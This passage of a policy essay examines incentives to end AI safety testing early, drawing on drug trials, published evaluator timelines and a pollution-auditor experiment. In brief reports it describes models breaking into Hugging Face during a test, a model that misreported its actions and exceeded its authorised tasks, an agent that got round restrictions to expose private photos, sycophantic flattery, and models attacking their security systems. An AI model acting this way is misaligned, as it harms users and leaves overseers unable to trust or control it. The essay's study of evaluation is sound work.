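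The bunching is well established, since even the FDA's objection confirms it, but the harm is still disputed. Carpenter and colleagues' account of the incentive is plausible whether or not the harm is real. Everyone can see a missed deadline, and the agency may quickly lose money for it, while a bad approval may take years to come to light, if it ever does. A reviewer can therefore have a reason to stop early even with no stake in the product.

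### How often sponsors get the result they want

Early stopping is one of many choices a sponsor can make. *Cannabis companies and the sponsorship of scientific research* describes a well-established "funding effect" across many fields, in which industry-funded studies favour the sponsor more often, even when their methods are equally good. Sponsors may leave bad results unpublished or choose designs that suit their product.

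*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* gives figures for 409 trials with industry funding. Results favoured the sponsor's product in 279 of the 303 trials (92%) funded entirely by industry and in 85 of the 106 (80%) funded jointly with others. The gap was similar between trials with an industry author (91%) and those without one (79%).

These figures can't separate bias from good judgement, because a company that tests only its most promising drugs will also get favourable results often. Suppose every good drug gets a favourable result. If 90% of the drugs on trial are good, a 92% success rate means that bad drugs get a favourable result about one time in five, and the likelihood ratio of that result is about 5. If only half of the drugs are good, bad ones get a favourable result 84% of the time and the ratio is 1.2. A reader who knows only the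 success rate can't tell which case is closer to the truth. The most-cited trials are also an unusual sample, since successes probably attract more citations than failures.

### What carries over to AI testing

AI tests for dangerous behaviour are more like the heart-safety part of the VIGOR trial than like a cancer trial that stops early because the drug appears to work. The cancer trial normally has to pass a stricter statistical test to stop early than it would at the planned end, whereas an AI tester can stop early simply because no dangerous behaviour has turned up yet.

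The effect of deadlines is also likely to carry over from drug trials to safety testing, because deadlines put pressure even on people who have no interest in sales. Moving a test from the developer to a public agency would remove the commercial stake, but the agency could still stop testing too soon if it had to decide by a launch date.

The main ethical argument for stopping a drug trial early is that continuing may withhold a life-saving drug from patients in the comparison group. This argument mostly doesn't apply to automated AI tests, which have no such patients. Delaying release may still deprive future users of some benefit, but the developer has to show what they would lose.

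An AI developer also doesn't face the same practical obstacles to finishing a test. Pharmacia couldn't easily have reassembled 16,602 patients, but a developer can restart most automated tests the next day, so "commercial reasons" are a weaker excuse for leaving one unfinished. A developer has a better excuse if the model has changed since the test began, whereas verapamil remained the same drug throughout Pharmacia's trial.

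Drug trials and AI tests differ most in their records. Drug trials have registered protocols with fixed endpoints, the outcomes that researchers commit in advance to measure. The editors could challenge the VIGOR paper because there was a planned cutoff date to dispute, a regulator had fuller data and a court could demand memos. AI tests often have neither a registered protocol nor a fixed endpoint. Without these, an outsider would have nothing to compare the report with if a developer stopped counting failures a month before successes.

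Safety testers could easily copy medicine's reporting rules. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the current guideline for reporting trials, recommends that authors state why a trial stopped early, who made the decision, what outside factors influenced it and what part the funder played. But such rules need enforcement. Of the 143 early-stopped trials in Montori and colleagues' review, 135 had reports that omitted at least one basic fact, such as the planned sample size or whether a stopping rule had guided the decision.

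## How long AI developers have tested, and what ended the testing

Researchers who study drug trials can compare a trial's planned end with its actual one. Those who study AI testing mostly have to rely on the dates that developers and evaluators chose to publish. For example, a developer may mention in a system card that an outside group had the model for a week, or an evaluator may report when its access began. We can use such dates to work out some testing windows, each running from a tester's first access to a model until the model's release or the deadline for results.

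*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects the published figures for outside testers up to April 2026. An AI model did much of the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so individual entries may be wrong. A checkpoint or snapshot is a saved version of a model that may still change before release.

| Model and release date | Outside tester | Length of access or testing | Version tested | Origin of the figure |
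|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Recruited experts | Recruitment began about 7 months before release | Not given | System card |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | Several groups | "A number of weeks" | February 2024 checkpoint | Technical report |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Recruited experts | About 2.5 months before release | Snapshots from several stages | System card |
| o1-mini, September 2024 | METR | 12 days | Not given | METR's report |
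| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | Not given | METR's report |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About 1 week | Not given | METR's report |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | Earlier checkpoint | System card |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days or "three weeks" | Not given | System card; METR's report |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks | Pre-release checkpoint | METR's report |
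| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AISI | Access began 7 days before release | Early snapshot | System card |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks | Pre-release checkpoint | METR's report |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | 8 days | Not given | System card |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | 1 week | Not given | System card |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days | Not given | System card |
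| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | 1 week | Not given | System card |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio, which tests for biological risks | 8 days | Two pre-release checkpoints | System card |

The figures for GPT-4 and GPT-4o cover whole programmes with many participants, while most of the later ones cover a single organisation's work, so the apparent fall in testing time from months to days may partly reflect this difference. METR's time with OpenAI's models did not fall steadily. It had six days with o1-preview in 2024, three weeks with GPT-5 in 2025 and two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November. AISI's time with new Claude models fell from about a week in late 2025 to three working days in February 2026, but three models are only weak evidence of a trend.

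The figures are also rough. OpenAI put METR's work on o3 and o4-mini at 15 days, and METR put it at three weeks. The length of access can also overstate the time spent testing. Apollo Research, a third-party evaluator, received its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before release but indicated that it had less time than that for testing. It declined to give a formal assessment because the experiments it wanted would have taken significant time to develop.

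Many other models went through outside tests of undisclosed length, which may have been longer or shorter than the disclosed ones. Developers have more reason to disclose a long testing period than a short one, but evaluators may prefer to disclose a short one because it explains why their findings are limited.

Developers' internal testing is even harder to time. It has no clear start because staff can test snapshots of a model during training, and no clear end if the release is staged. OpenAI spent "multiple weeks" attacking and strengthening GPT-5.6's safeguards before showing the model to anyone outside its testing programme. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), it released the model to a small group of partners first, in June 2026, at the US government's request. It kept testing during this preview. A preview like this gives testers more time and probably costs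 the developer less than a full delay.

For the newest models, publication dates are sometimes the only evidence of how long testing lasted. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a report on Claude Opus 5.5 dated September 22, 2026, the day Anthropic launched the model. METR must have had access before then, but the date doesn't show for how long.

### Faster tests or less testing

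In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for six months but was giving testers only days with o3. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that people involved described less thorough testing and too few resources, and said OpenAI wanted to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

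Better tests could explain a short testing period. In the running example, a tester with no stake in release needs only 5.7 batches on average if the tests are good, while a tester who gains 60 from release runs 8.7 with ordinary tests. Someone who only counted batches could therefore mistake the unbiased tester for the biased one. A short testing period is evidence of early stopping only if we also know what the tester accomplished in it.

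But automation speeds up some parts of testing much more than others. Windows Central reported that one of the *Financial Times*' sources said testers had discovered GPT-4's dangerous capabilities two months into the work. To reach the same point in one week, testers would have to work almost nine times as fast. A computer can easily run prompts that much faster, but somebody has to think of the prompts first.

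Some tests may also never have happened. OpenAI had committed to testing for misuse by training models further on custom data and checking whether they could then help someone make a biological weapon. According to the *Financial Times*, it had done this only with older, less capable models. OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini gave such a result for GPT-4o but not for newer models. OpenAI answered that no standard required this kind of test, and that it followed best practice and documented what it did. That is a fair response to a charge of rule-breaking, but it doesn't show what the newer models could do after such training.

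A former technical employee also called it bad practice to test a checkpoint instead of the version the company will release. OpenAI said that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. But even a small late change can invalidate some of the evidence from earlier tests.

OpenAI made a late change to GPT-5.5's safeguards. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed a problem, and that its external red-teaming campaigns, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses, had confirmed the fix. AISI could not properly test the final configuration, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's claim that the fix worked. This gap in testing is avoidable, since OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol two months later.

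In 2026, evaluators complained about limited computing as well as limited time. Some said they were getting days with a model instead of weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Several testers often share one connection to the model, and they reach its usage cap before they can run large tests.

Suppose the cap is 2,000 runs a day and four testers share it equally. After three weeks, each has 10,500 runs, and finding no failures supports an upper limit of 1 failure in 3,500 runs. A single tester with the full cap would have 14,000 runs after one week, enough for a limit of about 1 in 4,700. For automated tests, the number of runs therefore matters more than the number of days. A developer that reports a three-week window should also report how much the evaluator could use the model.

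Good test material has become expensive too. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that somebody had asked his company for a harder hacking benchmark, in which models exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. A single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and the other bidders include the Russian and North Korean governments. A benchmark with 20 flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone ran a test. One AI company dismissed the problem, telling Canal that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet.

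A safety test could harm people who never agreed to take part. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, during a safety test. Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive of Apollo Research, argued that release is no longer the important barrier, because a misaligned model can already do harm during training or internal tests. He and some other evaluators want outside testing during training. This would also give them more time, but the model would change after they tested it.

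### The GPT-4o update that some testers doubted

OpenAI has described one of its mistaken releases in detail. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it released a GPT-4o update in ChatGPT that flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

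OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that most results before the release were good. The model did well on automated evaluations, and the small number of users who tried the new version in A/B tests seemed to like it. But some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. Its tests for related problems, such as deception, mostly tracked progress and did not block releases, so no rule required the company to hold the update back. It launched the update because users had responded well, and later said this was "the wrong call".

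The A/B result was much weaker evidence than it looked. People often like flattery, so a sycophantic model can do as well in this test as a better model, which puts the likelihood ratio close to 1. OpenAI had also trained the update on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of rating it used in the A/B test. This is similar to repairing a model with a set of questions and then retesting it on those questions.

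OpenAI describes its decision as a choice between launching the update and withholding it because of a few testers' impressions. It could also have kept testing, taking a few days to build a test for what the testers had noticed. The delay would have done little harm, since users already had a working version of GPT-4o.

OpenAI relied on whether users liked the model, which is close to a measure of commercial success. Nothing in its account suggests that a rival or a launch date forced the decision. A commercial interest can therefore influence a decision like this even if nobody knowingly puts sales before safety.

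OpenAI has since promised to block launches over behaviour problems that it can't measure precisely, even when the A/B results are good. This should give testers' doubts more weight, although the company still decides how much.

OpenAI could withdraw the update within days because the model ran on its own computers. It can't withdraw an open-weight model, which anyone can download and keep. PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* (2025) reported that in July 2025 OpenAI delayed a planned open-weight model for the second time. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company needed more safety tests and didn't yet know how long they would take. It makes sense to require more evidence for a release that nobody can reverse, and Altman was right not to set a new date before the tests were done.

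### Releases that testing delayed

**GPT-6 Astra.** On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said that internal tests could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its next model, Astra. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company would expand its testing, pause internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements, and slow development until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI made this decision itself and voluntarily informed the White House.

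The company was applying a rule it had already written. Under its Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Such a model needs stronger safeguards during development and before release.

OpenAI kept testing Astra because the first results were inconclusive. The model scored 100% on an existing hacking benchmark, but OpenAI was concerned that the material had been in its training data, so the company built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, a component of web browsers. Experts also found that Astra could break out of a well-protected browser and run commands on the computer underneath. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that by September 1 the company had concluded that the model met the Critical threshold. The company would at first offer the most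 advanced hacking abilities only to a small group of testers. This is close to how a stopping rule should work, because a worrying result led to more tests and the company then restricted the release.

The rule was clearer about when to hold the model back than about when to release it. OpenAI required the safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and itself judged that they did. Some of its evidence was encouraging. In tests where models could attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their task, GPT-5.6 Sol without its safeguards tried to 56% of the time, and Astra never did. The strength of this result depends on how many tests OpenAI ran.

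Astra also refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI was relying on its other safeguards to stop the remaining requests, about one in twelve. It was still running a new round of attacks on its safeguards when it declared them sufficient. It released the model two days later, on September 3, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). The written rule did not determine when OpenAI had tested enough, though this doesn't prove that it stopped too soon.

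Outsiders can't tell how long the release was delayed, because OpenAI hadn't announced a release date. The model came out 27 days after the August announcement, but it might not have been ready much earlier. Testing was only one reason for the delay. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, to make its training systems more secure. It also held back a large training run for future versions until August 28, so later models may be delayed too.

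Competition made any delay more expensive. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic insisted that its safety measures were strong enough for it to carry on, while both it and OpenAI prepared to sell shares to the public. In February, Anthropic had weakened its commitment to pause, arguing that the world could become less safe if one developer paused and others did not.

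OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, less than four weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in tests the new model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less likely to give up on hard tasks. But Jain said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and telling users what it had done.

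It isn't clear what safety standard OpenAI applied. Jain told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but the newspaper didn't say which ones, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. Without the wording of the standard, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI wrote it before seeing the results, or whether OpenAI would reject any model that did worse than the last one. That rule would be odd because the standard would depend on how safe the previous model was.

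OpenAI announced the decision the day before its annual developer conference, where it has often presented new products. Losing a launch then was awkward, so the case is good evidence that a commercial stake doesn't always decide the outcome. Still, OpenAI only gave up some improvements for a while, since it could keep selling its main product, GPT-6 Astra, and it later moved on to GPT-6.2 Astra. After the summer's incidents, another misbehaving model would also have been unusually damaging to the company.

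Muse is a Meta agent that can use a person's email, calendar, payments and other apps. In April 2026 Meta postponed its release to make it more secure, then released it on September 8. Vishal Shah, a Meta vice president, told Katie Paul of Reuters that the extra work had allowed Muse to "hit the minimum bar". According to *Meta's New AI Agent Can Access Others Apps To Send Emails*, NDTV's version of the Reuters story, Meta's minimum requirements covered safety, security, privacy, model performance and other measures. Because the requirements included both safety and performance, we can't tell which of the two delayed the release.

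Meta's staff were still reporting faults in the week of the launch. In one case, an agent asked to identify the toys in pictures of a child's birthday party got round its restrictions and exposed a person's private photos. Shah said it was impossible to promise that Muse would never make a mistake. That is true, but this mistake had already happened. Whether Meta should have waited depends on how common such faults were and whether it had fixed them. Meta didn't respond to Reuters' questions about the incidents.

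The delay cost Meta about five months of subscriptions, at $20 or $100 a month, in a year when it expected to spend more than $130 billion on chips and other infrastructure. But few people would pay for an agent that exposes their photos. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made a similar argument in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *AI భద్రత కోసమే 'Muse' లాంఛ్ వాయిదా* (2026). He wrote that companies already have strong reasons to get safety right, because people won't want agents that don't do what they ask and companies face liability if their models cause harm. This is convincing for faults that customers notice, but less so for a model that helps its user attack someone else, because that customer may be satisfied and the victim may never learn which model was involved.

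On September 2 of the same month, Meta released another product, a model called Muse Spark 1.3, but held back the "max reasoning" version for additional safety tests, as Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026) reported. Holding back that version was sensible, since AISI's hacking tests showed that more computing power can bring out abilities that don't appear with less.

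### How much a delay proves

These cases show that test results can delay a release. They are much weaker evidence that developers make the same decisions as a tester with no commercial stake would, because even a developer with a large stake will withhold a model if the results are bad enough.

In the running example, where half of the models are safe, the tester with no stake withholds 56% of all models and the tester who gains 60 from release withholds 47%. If a tester of unknown type withholds a model, the likelihood ratio in favour of no stake is 56/47, or about 1.2. Four such decisions in a row would raise the ratio only to about 2.

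Developers also choose what to publicize, which further weakens this evidence. A developer gains from announcing a delay that makes it look careful, but has little reason to announce that its managers refused a request for another week of tests.

Outsiders occasionally learn about management's intentions from unhappy staff. In 2024, Windows Central reported a source's claim that OpenAI had sent out invitations to the GPT-4o launch party before its safety team ran the tests. If so, the testers were working towards a date chosen without their results. The invitations don't prove that OpenAI would have ignored a bad result, because it could still have cancelled the party, and it later dropped a launch the day before a conference.

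A record of the cases where managers ended testing that testers wanted to continue would be far more informative. OpenAI's account of the 2025 GPT-4o update comes close, but OpenAI published it only after users had run into the problem.

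## Outside evaluators who depend on the developer

An outside evaluator doesn't sell the model it tests, so it is well placed to say publicly that testing ended too soon. But it usually needs the developer's invitation to test an unreleased model. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that AI companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms.

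An evaluator that wants another invitation has a commercial stake even if it charges nothing. The size of the stake depends on how much a finding changes the evaluator's prospects, and on how much those prospects are worth:

stake = (chance of future work after a favourable finding − chance after an unfavourable one) × value of that work

Suppose an evaluator has a 90% chance of being invited back after a favourable finding and a 50% chance after an unfavourable one, and values the future work at 150. A favourable finding is then worth 0.4 × 150 = 60 more to the evaluator than an unfavourable one, as much as release was worth to the interested tester in the running example. The evaluator may never act on this incentive, but an outsider who can't observe the evaluator's motives has reason to prefer arrangements that reduce the gap between the two probabilities, the value of the future work,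 or both.

### What the developer controls

Money is the most obvious source of dependence, and METR has gone further than most organisations would to avoid it. METR is funded mainly by donations, and it can't accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies or donations made at their direction. It also earns a little from advising the European AI Office, and AISI is among its funders. But METR relies partly on free computing from AI companies for its own research and engineering as well as its evaluations, so a developer that withdrew this computing would disrupt much more than one evaluation. Donors could reduce this dependence by paying for the computing that METR's research and engineering need.

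Refusing fees also makes it harder to hire. METR's Beth Barnes writes in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that judging a developer's safety arguments takes people who might otherwise work at the AI companies, so METR has to compete with those companies for staff. In effect, METR's donors have to match the salaries set by the companies it evaluates.

Access is harder to replace than money. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes an early statement in which METR described its work with Anthropic, OpenAI and others as informal pilots and said it didn't yet have formal commitments of access. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) write in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that such work still relies on the goodwill of a small group of companies, and that the developer controls the terms whether or not it pays the evaluator. A government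 institute has no fees to lose, but it has the same problem wherever developers admit it voluntarily. AISI, for example, could not properly test the final version of GPT-5.5's safeguards.

The developer often sets the end date as well. SecureBio agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test GPT-6 Astra before release but got four, according to a disclosure that NPR describes. SecureBio therefore narrowed its assessment. This was the right response, because four days of testing could support a narrower claim better than a full assessment. But readers may still see SecureBio's name in a launch document and assume that the tests covered everything.

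Developers may also influence what an evaluator publishes. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, read the models' reasoning and review confidential evidence. METR wrote a private report for each company. The company could then decide which confidential evidence METR was allowed to publish, but it had no editorial control over the public report. This arrangement is sensible, but a company can still weaken a conclusion by blocking publication of the evidence for it.

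METR says in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that it stands by its conclusions but tried not to invite salient comparisons between the companies. A customer choosing between two models would want such a comparison. A reader who commented on the report pointed to a footnote that, in the reader's summary, says companies could leave the process silently at any time. If so, whole evaluations can disappear like the failed test campaigns described earlier, and readers could not tell whether only four companies had taken part or a fifth had left after seeing its private report.

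*Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) advises funders of AI projects to require publication by contract before there are any findings to suppress. The timing helps because a developer that expects its model to do well has little reason to refuse the clause, and it can't withdraw its consent after seeing the results.

Evaluators and developers' staff often belong to the same professional community, and some are friends. METR disclosed, NPR reports, that it works in a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff, and that some people on the project in question had close personal relationships with AI company employees. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths in their careers. An evaluator who hopes to work for the developer next year has a personal stake, even if their current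 employer refuses to take fees.

### When the stake prolongs testing

An evaluator can also gain by testing for too long. Suppose it cares about the running example's payoffs as much as the tester with no stake does, but also makes a profit of 0.5 on every batch. Each batch costs society 1, but the evaluator acts as if it cost 0.5, so it demands more evidence both to release a model and to give up on one. If its profit were 1 or more per batch, it would never stop testing as long as somebody paid for it.

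Strong fear of blame can make an evaluator withhold safe models without making it test much longer. An evaluator that would suffer as much from a missed hazard as everyone else combined acts as if the harm were twice as large, and tests for slightly longer. One that weighs the harm ten times as heavily as it should runs barely more batches than the tester with no stake, but it gives up on a model sooner and withholds a quarter of the safe ones. So an outsider checking for excessive fear of blame should look for refusals as well as long tests. An evaluator that got all of the blame for bad releases and no credit for good ones would do best never to clear any model.

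| Evaluator | Average batches | Expected value to society |
|---|---|---|
| No stake | 13.0 | 11.6 |
| Profits by 0.5 per batch | 16.8 | 10.4 |
| Counts the harm twice | 14.4 | 11.1 |
| Counts the harm ten times | 13.5 | 8.8 |
| Gains 60 from release | 8.7 | −8.7 |

In this example, a stake in release does far more damage than a stake in more testing, because an unnecessary batch of tests causes a loss of 1 and an unsafe release causes a loss of 480. The gap would be smaller if delay caused larger losses. But AI evaluators currently complain of too little time, so the stake in release is the more urgent problem.

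### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to reduce an evaluator's dependence comes from a two-year experiment involving factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and reported it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996, plants in Gujarat with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly audit. In the group the researchers studied, each plant hired and paid a private firm, whose staff visited three times a year to measure pollution in the plant's waste water and chimney gases. As safeguards, the rules already barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row and let the regulator strike off auditors who filed false reports.

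Regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the audit system didn't produce reliable information. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors presumably stopped testing early and filed reports without taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants in and around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. In 2009 the researchers randomly chose 233 plants to put under new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. They randomly assigned an auditor to each plant in the first group and paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and a modest profit. Independent engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers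 also tied pay to accuracy. The auditors whose readings were closest to the rechecks got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate got 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges rechecked plants in both groups so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with the colleges' measurements. The table combines their estimates for all the pollutants.

| Rules | Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | Readings within the legal limit, according to rechecks |
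|---|---|---|
| Old | 84.5% | 55.7% |
| New | 66.9% | 61.5% |

Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report a false pass. If they never reported a clean reading as a dirty one, then they passed about 65% of the readings that broke the limit under the old rules, and about 14% under the new rules. The likelihood ratio of a pass therefore rose from 1/0.65, or about 1.5, to about 7. At the old ratio, a pass gave the regulator very little information.

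The false reports also clustered just below the limit. For dust in chimney gases, auditors under the old rules put 73% of plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit. The rechecks found 19% of plants in that range and 59% above the limit. Auditors who invented readings apparently chose ones that would pass without attracting attention. An AI tester that regularly stops with just over the minimum evidence shows the same warning sign.

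Fifteen auditing firms worked under both sets of rules in the second year. The researchers found the same effect when they compared each firm's reports under the two sets, so the new rules didn't work simply by attracting more honest firms.

An independent survey about six months after the last audits found that average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which risked the regulator's harshest penalties if their pollution was reported accurately.

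The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them as a package. A non-randomized comparison suggests that the accuracy payments helped in the second year. Duflo and colleagues argue that each change needed the others. Without rechecks, a plant could bribe a better-paid auditor. With rechecks alone, auditors would still compete for customers by being lenient, and random assignment alone wouldn't help if the fee didn't cover the cost of taking measurements.

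Likewise, a tester in the running example runs no tests if it has to pay for them and gains too little from release. Making the evaluator independent of the developer is therefore not enough, because somebody still has to pay for the work and give the evaluator a reason to do it well.

A fixed fee and an assigned auditor also protect the plant. Duflo and colleagues note that an auditor free to name a price could "hold up" the plant by demanding as much as it would pay to avoid a bad report.

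There are two reasons to expect a smaller effect in AI. The researchers raised the money for the central fund, so the experiment doesn't show how companies would react if they had to pay into it themselves. The regulator could also punish plants severely, and had cut off water or power to about a tenth of them in the year before the study. An AI developer that faced milder penalties after a bad report would have less reason to change its behaviour.

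Rechecks, however, should work better in AI than in emissions auditing. A plant's emissions may change in the ten days between an audit and a recheck, so a disagreement isn't proof of dishonesty. A saved version of a model doesn't change, so a second evaluator can run the same test on it as long as the developer keeps it and grants access. Brocas and Carrillo's model suggests that even the possibility of a cheap recheck will improve the evidence gathered the first time.

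### Credit ratings and a simulated leaderboard

Credit-rating agencies have a similar conflict of interest when the company that issues a bond pays for its rating. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia, who compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake, as the formula for the evaluator's stake predicts. In 2008, New York's attorney general got rating agencies to agree to upfront payment. This prevents an issuer from withholding the fee after a bad rating, but the issuer can still take its next bond to another agency.

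The closest thing to an experiment on AI evaluators is a simulation in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) of a market with six fictional developers and an evaluator that ranks their models. In one version, the evaluator becomes a company that sells leaderboard entries. Developers can enter several times and keep their best score, and those that pay find out early roughly how much each skill will count in new tests.

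The researchers ran this version and an ordinary one side by side. In 30 pairs of runs, all the participants followed fixed rules. In two further pairs, language models made the decisions for the developers, the regulator and the funders. Selling entries made the market more concentrated in the runs with fixed rules, though chance could easily explain the difference. In both pairs with language models, it made the market less concentrated.

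The language-model runs also did not support the hypothesis that selling entries would shift customers towards developers that invest in safety. One developer gained about eight percentage points of the market while cutting the share of its budget spent on safety. The gap between published scores and users' satisfaction widened by about 0.01 in both runs. But two runs would move in the same direction half of the time even if there were no effect, and keeping the best of several scores inflates them anyway.

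Dave and colleagues present the simulation as a way to generate hypotheses, and it shouldn't be used for more than that. It also has little to do with stopping rules, since it covers paid entries to a leaderboard, not decisions about whether a model is safe to release. The Gujarat experiment is much better evidence about AI evaluators, even though it concerns textile factories.

### Comparing the safeguards

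The mildest safeguard is disclosure. The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, has written a voluntary standard called AEF-1. According to Dave and colleagues, it covers the evaluator's access to the model, payments that depend on the result, and when an evaluator should step aside. Evaluators that adopt it answer a list of questions about their working conditions and conflicts of interest. NPR reports that, under the standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days, far more than the four days SecureBio had with Astra.

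Disclosure lets readers discount a rushed evaluation, but it doesn't change what the evaluator stands to gain or lose. AEF-1 also applies to evaluators, but they can't make a developer wait. If one evaluator refuses to do an evaluation in less than 20 days, the developer can invite another. The standard would be harder for developers to get around if all qualified evaluators refused together.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) make a stronger proposal in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They would require auditors to disclose their financial relationships and to wait for a cooling-off period before moving between auditing and industry in either direction. They would also standardise audit terms so that a developer can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and an oversight body would be able to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The risk of losing accreditation would discourage careless passes,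 as the threat of being struck off was meant to do in Gujarat. The Gujarat auditors had little to fear until somebody started rechecking their readings, so accreditation needs rechecks too. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) suggests legal safe harbours for third-party evaluators. An evaluator that can test a released model without fear of a lawsuit depends less on the developer's goodwill, but this testing happens too late to affect the release.

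Embedded evaluators work inside the company with roughly an employee's access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes the first two attempts. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. After the Hugging Face break-in, staff from METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, spent six days at OpenAI, but they couldn't query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data.

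Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter. The developer would have a narrow right to remove sensitive information, and the evaluator would say whether the removals affected its conclusions. Serious concerns would go to the board or another oversight body.

Having an outside evaluator work at the company all year could do more than the other proposals to expose testing that ended too soon. Unlike an evaluator brought in for a week before launch, which sees only its own tests, a year-round evaluator could also see the developer's tests and record cases where managers ended testing that their staff wanted to continue. But the evaluator's contract has to allow it to publish those cases.

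An evaluator who shares an office with the developer's staff may come to share their outlook. Duflo and colleagues cite psychologists who suggest that auditors can't remain impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Kalkar and colleagues worry that embedding will make it normal for companies to set the terms of their own evaluation, and report that tensions over publishing findings have already appeared. Accenture also has other business with Anthropic, which gives it a larger stake in Anthropic's goodwill than the contract for embedded evaluators alone would.

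Rotating embedded evaluators every few years doesn't work well if the developer chooses the replacement. Gujarat's auditors had to leave a plant after three years, but they still filed false reports, and a reputation for leniency helped them win work at the next plant. Rotation weakens an evaluator's incentive to please one client for repeat business, but the evaluator still gains from pleasing clients in general.

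Assigning the evaluator deals with this more directly. Developers would pay into a fund by a fixed rule, and an outside body would choose who tests each model and pay them from the fund. If it chooses at random from qualified evaluators, a favourable finding doesn't improve an evaluator's chance of future work, so the first factor in the formula is zero. This is the only proposal that resembles what worked in Gujarat. It would also need random rechecks, and the body that runs the fund would need protection from the companies that pay into it.

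### Objections to assigning evaluators

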